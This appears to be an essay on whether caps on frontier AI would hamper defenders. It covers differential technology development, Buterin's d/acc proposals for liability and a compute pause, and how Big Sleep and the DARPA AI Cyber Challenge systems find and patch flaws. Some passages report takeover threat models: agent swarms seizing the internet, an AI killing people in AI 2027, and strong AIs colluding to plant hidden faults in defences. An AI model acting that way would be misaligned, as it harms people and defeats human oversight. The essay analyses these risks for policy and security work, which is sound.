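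Developers often say that defenders need the next model because attackers will soon have one like it. Supporters of a cap can answer that defenders would not need the next model for protection if nobody trained it. The companies' leaders have made this easier to argue by describing dangers that come from models companies like theirs would build. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in substance that developers may have to slow down to give "society time to harden" around new levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei feared in September 2026 that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

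Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a good test of this case. Lawfare describes how Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and patch flaws before attackers could use them, and suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been all that defenders needed. The model added to the threat by making flaws faster and cheaper to find, but the flaws were already in Firefox, and a patient human or a foreign intelligence agency could have found them. Each patch protects users from those attackers too.

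The argument also weakens if another developer would have reached the same capability anyway. If a rival is six months behind, the leading company can delay the threat by at most six months by holding back, and its country's defenders lose the chance to use that lead to patch first. Amodei reasons this way when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down.

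Supporters of a cap have their best case in biology. Mozilla can ship a patch in days or weeks, but a vaccine needs trials and factories. A model that helped people design both viruses and vaccines could therefore lead to new viruses long before vaccines against them were ready, and giving defenders a few weeks of private access would hardly matter. However, a pause of only six months would also do little for a vaccine programme that takes years.

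## The case for building defences first

People who hold the third position want to build protective technologies early and get them to the people who need them, whatever happens to frontier models. They argue that defences need a head start, just as work on a vaccine that takes years to develop has to begin before the virus appears. Their best-known spokesman is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He also wants the means to slow AI down, so he doesn't fit on either side of the argument about disarming defenders.

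### Changing the order of inventions

The idea is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and helped cities under attack defend themselves, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also conjectured that people will sooner or later obtain every important capability that is possible, as long as science and technology continue. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but a delay can be enough if protection arrives in the meantime. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages began,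 and thinks this would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). Funders and regulators might delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. A safety technology reduces risk by modifying the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does for a power station. A substitute makes the dangerous technology unnecessary, as petroleum did with whale oil. A defensive technology protects people from its effects. This approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to have some control over when it arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible. They wrote in an earlier summary of the paper that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which is relevant to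 AI that finds software flaws because such AI already exists.

Sandberg also reviews past attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body makes the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved. A treaty banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Frontier models fit both patterns, because they need large, visible data centres but many companies and governments badly want them.

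None of the bans he examined was completely effective, so it makes sense to have defences ready in case a ban on AI fails. But even an imperfect ban can give defenders several years to prepare, so the risk of failure is a poor reason to reject one.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) responds to Marc Andreessen, who wanted AI companies to build as fast as they could. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he doesn't expect the profit motive to produce the right technologies on its own. He notes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

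He calls his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He acknowledges that it draws on differential technological development, and he puts more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds:

- **Macro physical defence** protects people and infrastructure on a large scale. One example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that has helped to keep Ukraine connected during the war.
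- **Micro physical defence** protects against disease, for example by filtering the air in buildings.
- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks where people can easily agree who the attacker is. Many phones now have a separate security chip that can stay protected even if somebody hacks the rest of the phone.
- **Info defence** deals with cases where that is harder to agree on, such as misleading posts. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows corrections that users from across the political spectrum have approved.

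These examples need little or no AI, so a cap on training would not affect them. The argument that limits disarm defenders therefore applies to only part of what Buterin wants to build.

Buterin favours defence partly for political reasons. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it could survive this way partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. He hopes defensive technology can give everyone the protection that mountains gave the Swiss. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

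Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, describes a choice between defences that "armor the sheep" and those that "hunt down all the wolves". An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room without anyone needing to know who is infected. Catching every would-be attacker in advance would require watching everyone, and a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

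Switzerland is only one country, and Buterin also credits its political skill. The argument about filters and secure computers is stronger because it doesn't depend on Swiss history. But some defences need a central supplier. Most phone owners rely on the manufacturer for patches, so a safer phone doesn't necessarily make its owner more independent.

### Liability and a worldwide pause

In his 2023 essay, Buterin offered no definite plan for slowing dangerous AI, but he wondered whether people might support a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI. In each of nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it.

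Critics in the AI safety community told Buterin that building defences was not enough. They said people could build all these defences if they had half a century to prepare, but AI that matches humans might be only three years away. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) found this the most compelling objection to his essay and answered it with two measures.

Buterin would start with legal liability, which would let people sue for damage that an AI causes. He thinks making users liable gives the best incentives, because they decide how to use a model. Since some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he also considers liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A company with a poorly protected data centre would then have a strong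 financial reason to secure it. A small hospital would have the same reason, but if it had no security staff, it could face a new legal risk without becoming any more secure.

Liability doesn't solve the problem of armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. If he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

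To make this possible, manufacturers would put a control chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer machines. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so nobody could exempt an army's devices. Buterin thinks the scheme would do developers little harm until an emergency came.

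Buterin's pause would be much harder on defenders than a cap on new training, which leaves existing models running. A security company would lose any model that ran on controlled hardware, and the all-or-nothing design would rule out an exemption for hospitals or software maintainers. Defenders could still use small models on ordinary computers. Buterin doesn't discuss the loss to defenders, but he evidently accepts it for a year or two.

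The short duration also makes technical sense. A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the computing power. If better methods continued to reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI's treaty authors cite, developers could make up for the loss in

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

For a 99% cut, the figure is about 4.2 years. Progress would probably slow during the pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but the cut would still become less effective over time. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants to use the time to build defences.

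He has kept to this combination since. In his July 2025 essay, he says slowing superintelligent AI is "still good" and that its arrival would be safer in ten years than in three. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no military exemption, and points out that the hardware security needed for good defence would also help inspectors check compliance.

In March 2026, Vitalik Buterin disagreed with Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI data centres (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). But he again preferred the ability to cut computing power by 90–99%, so his objection to Sanders's proposal doesn't make him an opponent of restraint in general.

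### What a head start is worth

Another way to put defence first is to give defenders a new capability before attackers have it. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon proposed this in a May 2025 report, which they summarise in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). They wanted AI developers to form small, trusted coalitions with organisations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, and use AI to test and patch that software. Anthropic began a similar effort in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

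They call their strategy "differential access", where "differential" refers to the gap between defenders' and attackers' capabilities. Society can widen that gap by helping defenders as well as by keeping tools from attackers.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She argues for using this time to build resilience, since the capability will spread eventually. The buffer may be short, since Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag between frontier and open-weight models at about eight months.

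A simple model shows how the length of the head start combines with the speed of repair. Suppose a new AI model can find a fixed set of flaws, and defenders steadily repair them at a rate r per month. If attackers get an equally good model after H months, the share of flaws still open is

share left = e^(−r × H)

If defenders repair flaws at a rate of 0.1 a month and have an eight-month head start, about 45% of the flaws are still open when attackers catch up. Doubling either the repair rate or the head start reduces that to about 20%. Faster repair and a longer head start are therefore interchangeable, but extra time does not help if nobody repairs anything.

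Real repair is less steady than the model assumes, because some old machines will never get a patch and programmers keep adding flaws. But the model still helps to judge a cap. A cap that doubled the head start and slowed repair by a third would leave fewer flaws open, because r × H, the repair rate times the head start, would rise by a third. A cap that lengthened the head start by a quarter and halved the repair rate would leave defenders worse off.

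The cap's effect on H depends on its level. If governments set it at today's frontier, open-weight developers could still match today's best models in about eight months, although no stronger model would follow. A much lower cap, such as MIRI's, would hold back those developers too, until somebody stole a strong model or learned to train one with less computation.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that limiting access to AI could leave organisations unprepared if defences do not improve in the meantime. They compare this to China's experience in the Covid-19 pandemic. China kept the virus largely out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people had not taken them. When the restrictions ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

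Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme to decide who needs help first, turn models into usable tools and get those tools to defenders. Water and power companies and makers of widely shared software would be among the first. A hospital can't do much with a login to a frontier model, so engineers would have to adapt the model to hospital equipment and test it on a simulated network first. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest sending engineers to work alongside staff at organisations that can't hire experts.

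This account of what a head start requires is convincing, but much of the work could go ahead with existing models under a cap, as could the routine maintenance that Saxe's agents would do.

Giving trusted defenders a head start suits software better than some other fields. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* explains that defenders can use AI-discovered flaws for large-scale patching almost as readily as attackers can use them for hacking, and that other risks may need a different response. It also warns that schools, hospitals and utilities outside the access programmes may move to services run by the few large companies inside them. They might well be safer there, but they would depend on a handful of powerful suppliers, which Buterin created d/acc to avoid. Both approaches put defence first, but they differ on who should hold the tools.

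### Tools that serve both sides

Favouring defensive technology requires deciding what counts as defensive, which is difficult. Buterin admits that no classification will be perfect. He says that nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is neutral, and that a technology's role may change over time. But he argues that people still find "freedom" a useful principle even though it has unclear boundaries too.

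Building defences first works for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but less well for AI that finds software flaws, since the same discovery can lead to a patch or an exploit. Such AI is a central example of defensive AI, and Buterin doesn't say what to do about this problem in his comparison with freedom.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest a more practical approach of sorting tasks within a field. They would favour tools that write patches, list an organisation's machines, correct their settings or respond to an intrusion. Developers could train models specifically for this work. A few of these tools would also help attackers, since an intruder can use a list of machines too, but defenders would usually gain more.

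Buterin's own answer for software is to make bug-finding tools widely available. If only attackers have an excellent tool, he expects them to find many flaws, but developers who also have it can search every program for flaws and remove them before release. He concedes that this view is more optimistic than the mainstream one among cybersecurity experts. His argument also applies mainly to new software, and hospitals will be running old software for years.

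Some defences may also be impossible to build first. Sandberg notes that some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass. If the best automatic patching tools depend on a frontier model, defenders can't have them until somebody trains that model, and training it also creates the means of attack. Developers can still restrict access to the model until the patches are ready, but opponents of a cap have a real point about defences of this kind.

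### Defending against a stronger system

A head start is little use if the attacker is an AI far more capable than anything the defenders have. Buterin addresses this problem in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, AI companies race ahead and an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everybody else's defences much as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. The defences don't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

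By his own account, this works only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and it doesn't have enough influence over information to persuade people that they needn't defend themselves. These conditions are hard to meet, particularly if defenders rely on AI to design their protection. If the strongest systems cooperated with one another, they could supply defences with hidden faults. A simple program can check a mathematical proof about software regardless of who wrote it, but checking a vaccine requires trials.

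The size of the leader's advantage matters too. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same, but that it increases if growth is faster than exponential. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead of a rival is always twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead contains six doublings and the leader is 64 times as capable. A defence that could cope with a twofold advantage might be useless against a 64-fold one.

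Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants capabilities to spread widely enough for others to keep up, and he opposes the idea that American companies must race to beat China. He would not speed up frontier AI merely because its developers published the results. If the leader improves too quickly for anyone to keep up, sharing more tools won't close the gap. In that case, d/acc needs the restraint Buterin added in 2025.

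## How Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge systems find and repair flaws

How much a cap on AI would hamper software defenders depends partly on how their tools work, which two projects from 2023 to 2025 show in detail. Google's Big Sleep is a language model that hunts for flaws with a human researcher's tools. The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition between fully automatic repair systems. Both relied on models that are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are out of date, but newer tools follow much the same steps.

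### The tools Big Sleep uses

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a Google project that Glazunov and Brand (2024) designed to mimic how a human security researcher works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* lists four tools. A code browser lets the model move around a program too large to read at once. A Python tool lets it do calculations and build precise inputs. A debugger runs the target program on those inputs and shows what happens, and a reporting tool passes on the model's progress.

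The researchers compile the target program with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks on the program's use of memory. In the image library that trusted a false length, these checks would stop the program as soon as it read past the end of the image data. A crash like that is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the system can check the model's claims automatically. Maintainers then don't have to read a false report each time the model guesses wrong.

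Big Sleep, a collaboration between Google Project Zero and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, began by looking for variants, which are flaws similar to one already fixed. Project Zero kept seeing attackers exploit variants, and fuzzing wasn't catching them. A past fix also gives the model a definite place to start, which suits it better than an open-ended request to find a flaw.

### The SQLite flaw of 2024

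In 2024 the team tried this on SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. They collected recent changes to its code and removed the trivial ones. They then gave the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, each remaining change and the programmer's description of it, and asked it to search the current code for related problems.

The successful run started from a large change to how SQLite handles query conditions. The model read the functions where SQLite seemed most likely to still handle some conditions wrongly. It then adapted a test that came with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed an optional module that this copy of SQLite didn't have. The model identified the problem from the error message, searched the code for a built-in alternative and chose generate_series, which produces a list of numbers.

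This led to a crash, though from a slightly different bug than the one the model was looking for. Google Project Zero says the same often happens to human researchers. The model had been vague about what it was trying to trigger, but after the crash it explained the cause precisely and wrote a one-line query that reproduced it:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a special code for ROWID, the row's own identifier. The faulty function subtracts 1 from the column number to get a position in a short list. For the columns it expects, the result is 0, 1 or 2. For ROWID it is

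−1 − 1 = −2

so the program writes to memory two places before the start of the list. In Google's tests this damaged a pointer that the program used a moment later, which an attacker could probably have exploited.

SQLite's source code already contained a check that the position was between 0 and 2, and this check caused the crash. But the check runs only in test builds, so the version that users install would have continued and corrupted its own memory.

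The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release. This is the ideal outcome for defenders because there was no patch gap and nobody had to install a fix.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

People had been fuzzing SQLite for years, so Google Project Zero looked into why nobody had found a flaw that a one-line query could trigger. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds inputs to the target. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, used a harness that left out generate_series, the function with the flaw. Another harness included an older version of the function that didn't have the flaw. A third setup covered the program that Big Sleep had tested, but few people seem to have used it.

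The team then ran that third setup for 150 hours of processor time, but the fuzzer didn't find the flaw, even though they had checked that the sample inputs included the words "generate_series" and "rowid". Fuzzers usually keep inputs that reach new code and vary them further. That was little help here, probably because harmless queries run the same line and only the value −1 does any damage. Random changes to a query also tend to produce nonsense that SQLite rejects immediately.

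Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. But the team called the results highly experimental and thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective. The model had also learned a great deal about SQLite in training, an advantage it might not have with a hospital's private software.

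### CVE-2025-6965

In July 2025, Google said that Big Sleep had helped to stop an attack. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence staff had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed the signs to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify it as another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965.

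Anyone can look up the flaw, but Google is the only source for the claim that an attack was foiled. Google says that only the attackers knew of the flaw, that they were about to use it, and that Big Sleep identified it from signs of the coming attack. Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the signs were.

If the account is accurate, people again gave the model its starting point, this time using intelligence that few defenders could gather. The Record also reports that by then Big Sleep had found multiple real-world flaws and exceeded the company's expectations.

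A larger figure from August 2026 comes from a different Google tool. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a chain of AI agents at Google's Mandiant found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, while Mandiant was investigating a theft of companies' source code. The tool looks for flaws such as missing permission checks, which don't usually crash a program and so can't always be confirmed by a crash. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and a human consultant then reproduces the attack before the finding counts.

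### CodeMender

Google's CodeMender both finds and repairs flaws. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in October 2025 and said that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes over six months to open-source projects, some of which had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, still gave the total as 72 in July 2026.

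By then Google was offering CodeMender to business customers as a preview. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) explains that the tool scans a customer's code, then builds an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment to prove that a flaw is real. It then writes and tests a patch, which a developer has to approve. Customers can choose among Google's generally available models, but only governments and trusted partners can use a version with a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

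Later that month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, initially for memory flaws in C and C++ programs. The fuzzer searches for crashes without a frontier model. When it finds a crash, CodeMender uses a frontier model to trace the cause and write a patch. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping the fuzzer: it produces almost no false reports, and continuous scanning with a frontier model would be too expensive for most projects. Google engineers are reviewing the patches for now, since maintainers already receive more AI-written submissions than they can easily handle.

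### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. ARPA-H, a health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the competition. Its authors include members of the winning team and some of the organisers, so they are partly assessing their own work.

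Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers took real open-source programs and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand and used past ones only as inspiration, because a model might remember old flaws from its training. The scored part of the final had 63 planted flaws in 48 tasks. Some tasks required a system to search a whole program, while others required it to examine a single change, as a maintainer does when reviewing new code. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, so the systems could find only real ones. Those eight tasks included all three medical programs in the final.

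Every scored task came with at least one harness, so the systems did not have to decide what the fuzzer should test, a problem that had helped to hide the SQLite flaw.

A team earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw, up to 6 for a patch and up to 1 for judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was valid. Linking the findings that belonged to the same flaw could earn up to 7 more points, and linking them wrongly cost points. The value of a proof, patch or judgement fell steadily to half by the deadline:

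points earned = full points × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × time allowed))

A patch submitted halfway through a task earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. The organisers tested each patch against every input that any team had found for that flaw, so a patch that blocked only one route to the flaw would usually fail.

The organisers then multiplied the score for each task by an accuracy factor. If r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate,

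accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. The scoring was deliberately lenient to encourage experiments. A maintainer would probably be much less forgiving if half the patches were wrong.

### Inside a cyber reasoning system

A cyber reasoning system finds, confirms and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. Most of the finalists combined fuzzing with program analysis, which uses conventional software to trace how code and data connect, and with language models, which read the code and write new inputs or patches.

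Suppose such a system has to test a program that reads PDF files. It starts many fuzzers at once, often with sample files collected before the contest. When the fuzzers get stuck, a language model reads the code blocking them and writes a short Python script to produce a file that will get past it.

A script is useful because it can follow the rules of a file format. If part of a PDF is compressed, a fuzzer that changes a random byte usually breaks the compression, and the program rejects the file. A script can write the harmful content and then compress it correctly. An obstacle of this kind kept ordinary fuzzing from ever reaching one of the planted flaws in PDFBox, a PDF library.

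Meanwhile, analysis tools and a language model list places in the code that look dangerous. The system drops the unlikely ones, and for each remaining one the model tries to write an input that reaches it and triggers a crash. The system passes failed attempts to the fuzzers, since a near miss may need only a small change. In some systems the fuzzers also send back inputs that reached a suspicious line without crashing the program.

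After a crash, the system checks whether it has already reported the same flaw, then starts the repair. A language model writes a patch, often after a separate step to work out the cause. The system rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the result and tries again. Two teams also briefly fuzzed some patched programs to catch incomplete fixes.

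The AI Cyber Challenge finalists relied on language models to different degrees. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and analysis and used language models for minor jobs such as writing sample inputs. Another finalist, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, ran ordinary fuzzers and added 23 strategies based on language models.

### What each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws a standard fuzzer could find on its own, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours for each run. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Many Java inputs had to follow complicated rules, and some of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

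The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit. Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to ordinary fuzzing and found several of these flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a single change to the code. Similarly, Big Sleep did well when people told it where to start.

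So fuzzing without a language model could have found most of the C flaws but very few of the Java ones. Repair depended much more on language models, since all seven teams used them to write patches.

To see how much of the repair work was easy, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming assistant, and a basic patching agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Between them, they correctly repaired 36 of the 63 flaws.

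But human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the basic agent's. Some of the rejected patches dealt with an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The experiment cost about $340 in model fees, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

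The competing systems correctly repaired 16 flaws that the two agents couldn't. The better systems tested a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model review its own failures. They still made mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues consider accurate automatic patching unsolved.

Reliability affected the final scores more than any particular technique did. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Another finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw and then ran out of resources. Team Atlanta's system scored in every phase and built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped.

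Zhang and colleagues, some of whom were on the winning team, conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. This doesn't flatter the team, since it suggests that they won as much by keeping their system running as by having better ideas.

### Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori

Team Atlanta's researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Their system, Atlantis, ran many independent methods in parallel, and the team considered a method worth including if it found anything the others missed. It had eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a patch that passed the checks.

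Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, did almost the opposite with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-range model is good enough for a well-defined task.

Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, gave language models the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, looked for possible bugs, filtered them and then tried to prove and repair those that remained. It earned the most points for finding flaws in Java, but fewer than a third of its patches were correct. It would have come second without the accuracy penalty.

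The model names in this table come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, slides by Carney, DARPA's programme manager. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues or are calculated from theirs.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Most-used models | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
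| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Total spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Correct patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Share of patches correct | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Total spending per correct patch | $3,300 | $2,100 | $1,600 |

The table leaves out the cost of checking Theori's patches, and they look inexpensive only for that reason. For each correct patch, someone would have had to read and reject about two wrong ones.

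OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT models and Anthropic's Claude were all general-purpose commercial models. Team Atlanta also used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, which it had trained further to find relevant code for its patches. Zhang and colleagues note that the contest gave teams little reason to invest in open-weight models. Further training was expensive, its results were uncertain, and the data was hard to get, so prompting a commercial frontier model was more predictable and cost-effective. The fact that most of the systems didn't use open-weight models therefore doesn't show that those models would have failed.

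A cap on new training would have left all these systems working, but withdrawing a model would have affected some more than others. Team Atlanta and Theori had software for switching between providers, while Trail of Bits spent about 98% of its model budget with Anthropic. If Anthropic had suddenly had to turn off its models, as it did with two of them in June 2026, Trail of Bits would probably have needed to make urgent changes to its system, Buttercup.

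### The results of the final

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Carney's slides listed 70 planted flaws, which made the detection rate 77%. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rate to 86%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected figure.

DARPA says that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched. The teams found 54 flaws and patched 43, or 80% of those they found.

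These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found or patched it, so a defender who ran just one would have done worse. In the 2024 semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better models and systems probably explain much of the improvement, but the organisers also changed the tasks and relaxed the rules. In the semifinal, for example, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself.

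The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. On their list, 14 of the 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or call itself too many times. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service but usually not to take it over. The C flaws included more dangerous memory errors, such as one in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

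DARPA says that patches took 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal. That time may count from the discovery of the flaw. It probably doesn't count from the start of the task, because Zhang and colleagues report that teams submitted the average patch about 24% of the way through the time allowed, which is nearly an hour and a half into a six-hour task and almost three hours into a 12-hour one. The measurement ends when the system submits the patch, before any maintainer has accepted it or any user has installed it.

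The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 (23%) on language models. Most of the rest paid for the cloud computers that ran the fuzzers and other software. Spending is a poor measure of the models' importance, because they wrote the patches and helped find most of the Java flaws.

DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per successful task, is easy to misunderstand. A success could be a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a set of linked findings. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so DARPA probably counted duplicates. Counting each flaw once, the seven teams found 72 planted and real flaws, at a cost of about

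$359,000 ÷ 72 ≈ $5,000 per flaw

This cost is still within the range DARPA gives for bug bounties, from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. It overstates what a defender running only one system would pay, because seven teams were paying to search the same code. But it leaves out what the teams spent building their systems over two years.

### After the competition

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Anyone, including attackers, can now run them, although most need access to a commercial model.

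DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. They received $830,000 of the money. These results are better evidence of the systems' usefulness than the results of the final, because the flaws were real and the teams had to work with the maintainers.

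The teams had to change their systems for this work. The competition systems produced data for a scoring program, but maintainers need reports a person can read. Real software also accepts a wider range of inputs than the contest required. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because a device's built-in software usually comes as machine code without the source code.

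Members of the teams told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools cost far less to run than the large AI companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realising it and find only minor bugs. The teams are promoting their own tools. Their systems mostly run on paid models from the large AI companies, so the saving comes from using those models more sparingly.

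Getting infrastructure operators to use the tools has been harder. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. In the most successful project so far, Trail of Bits and the US health department have fixed many flaws in medical devices with the help of hospitals and their suppliers.

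## Whether finding software flaws takes the strongest models

The AI Cyber Challenge systems found most of the planted flaws using models that are now well behind the best available. Opponents of limits can fairly reply that the organisers had prepared the programs for testing, and that flaws in heavily tested real software are harder to find. A cap on new models would weaken defenders a lot if only the strongest model can find those harder flaws, but much less if an older model with better tools can find most of them.

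### The Firefox numbers

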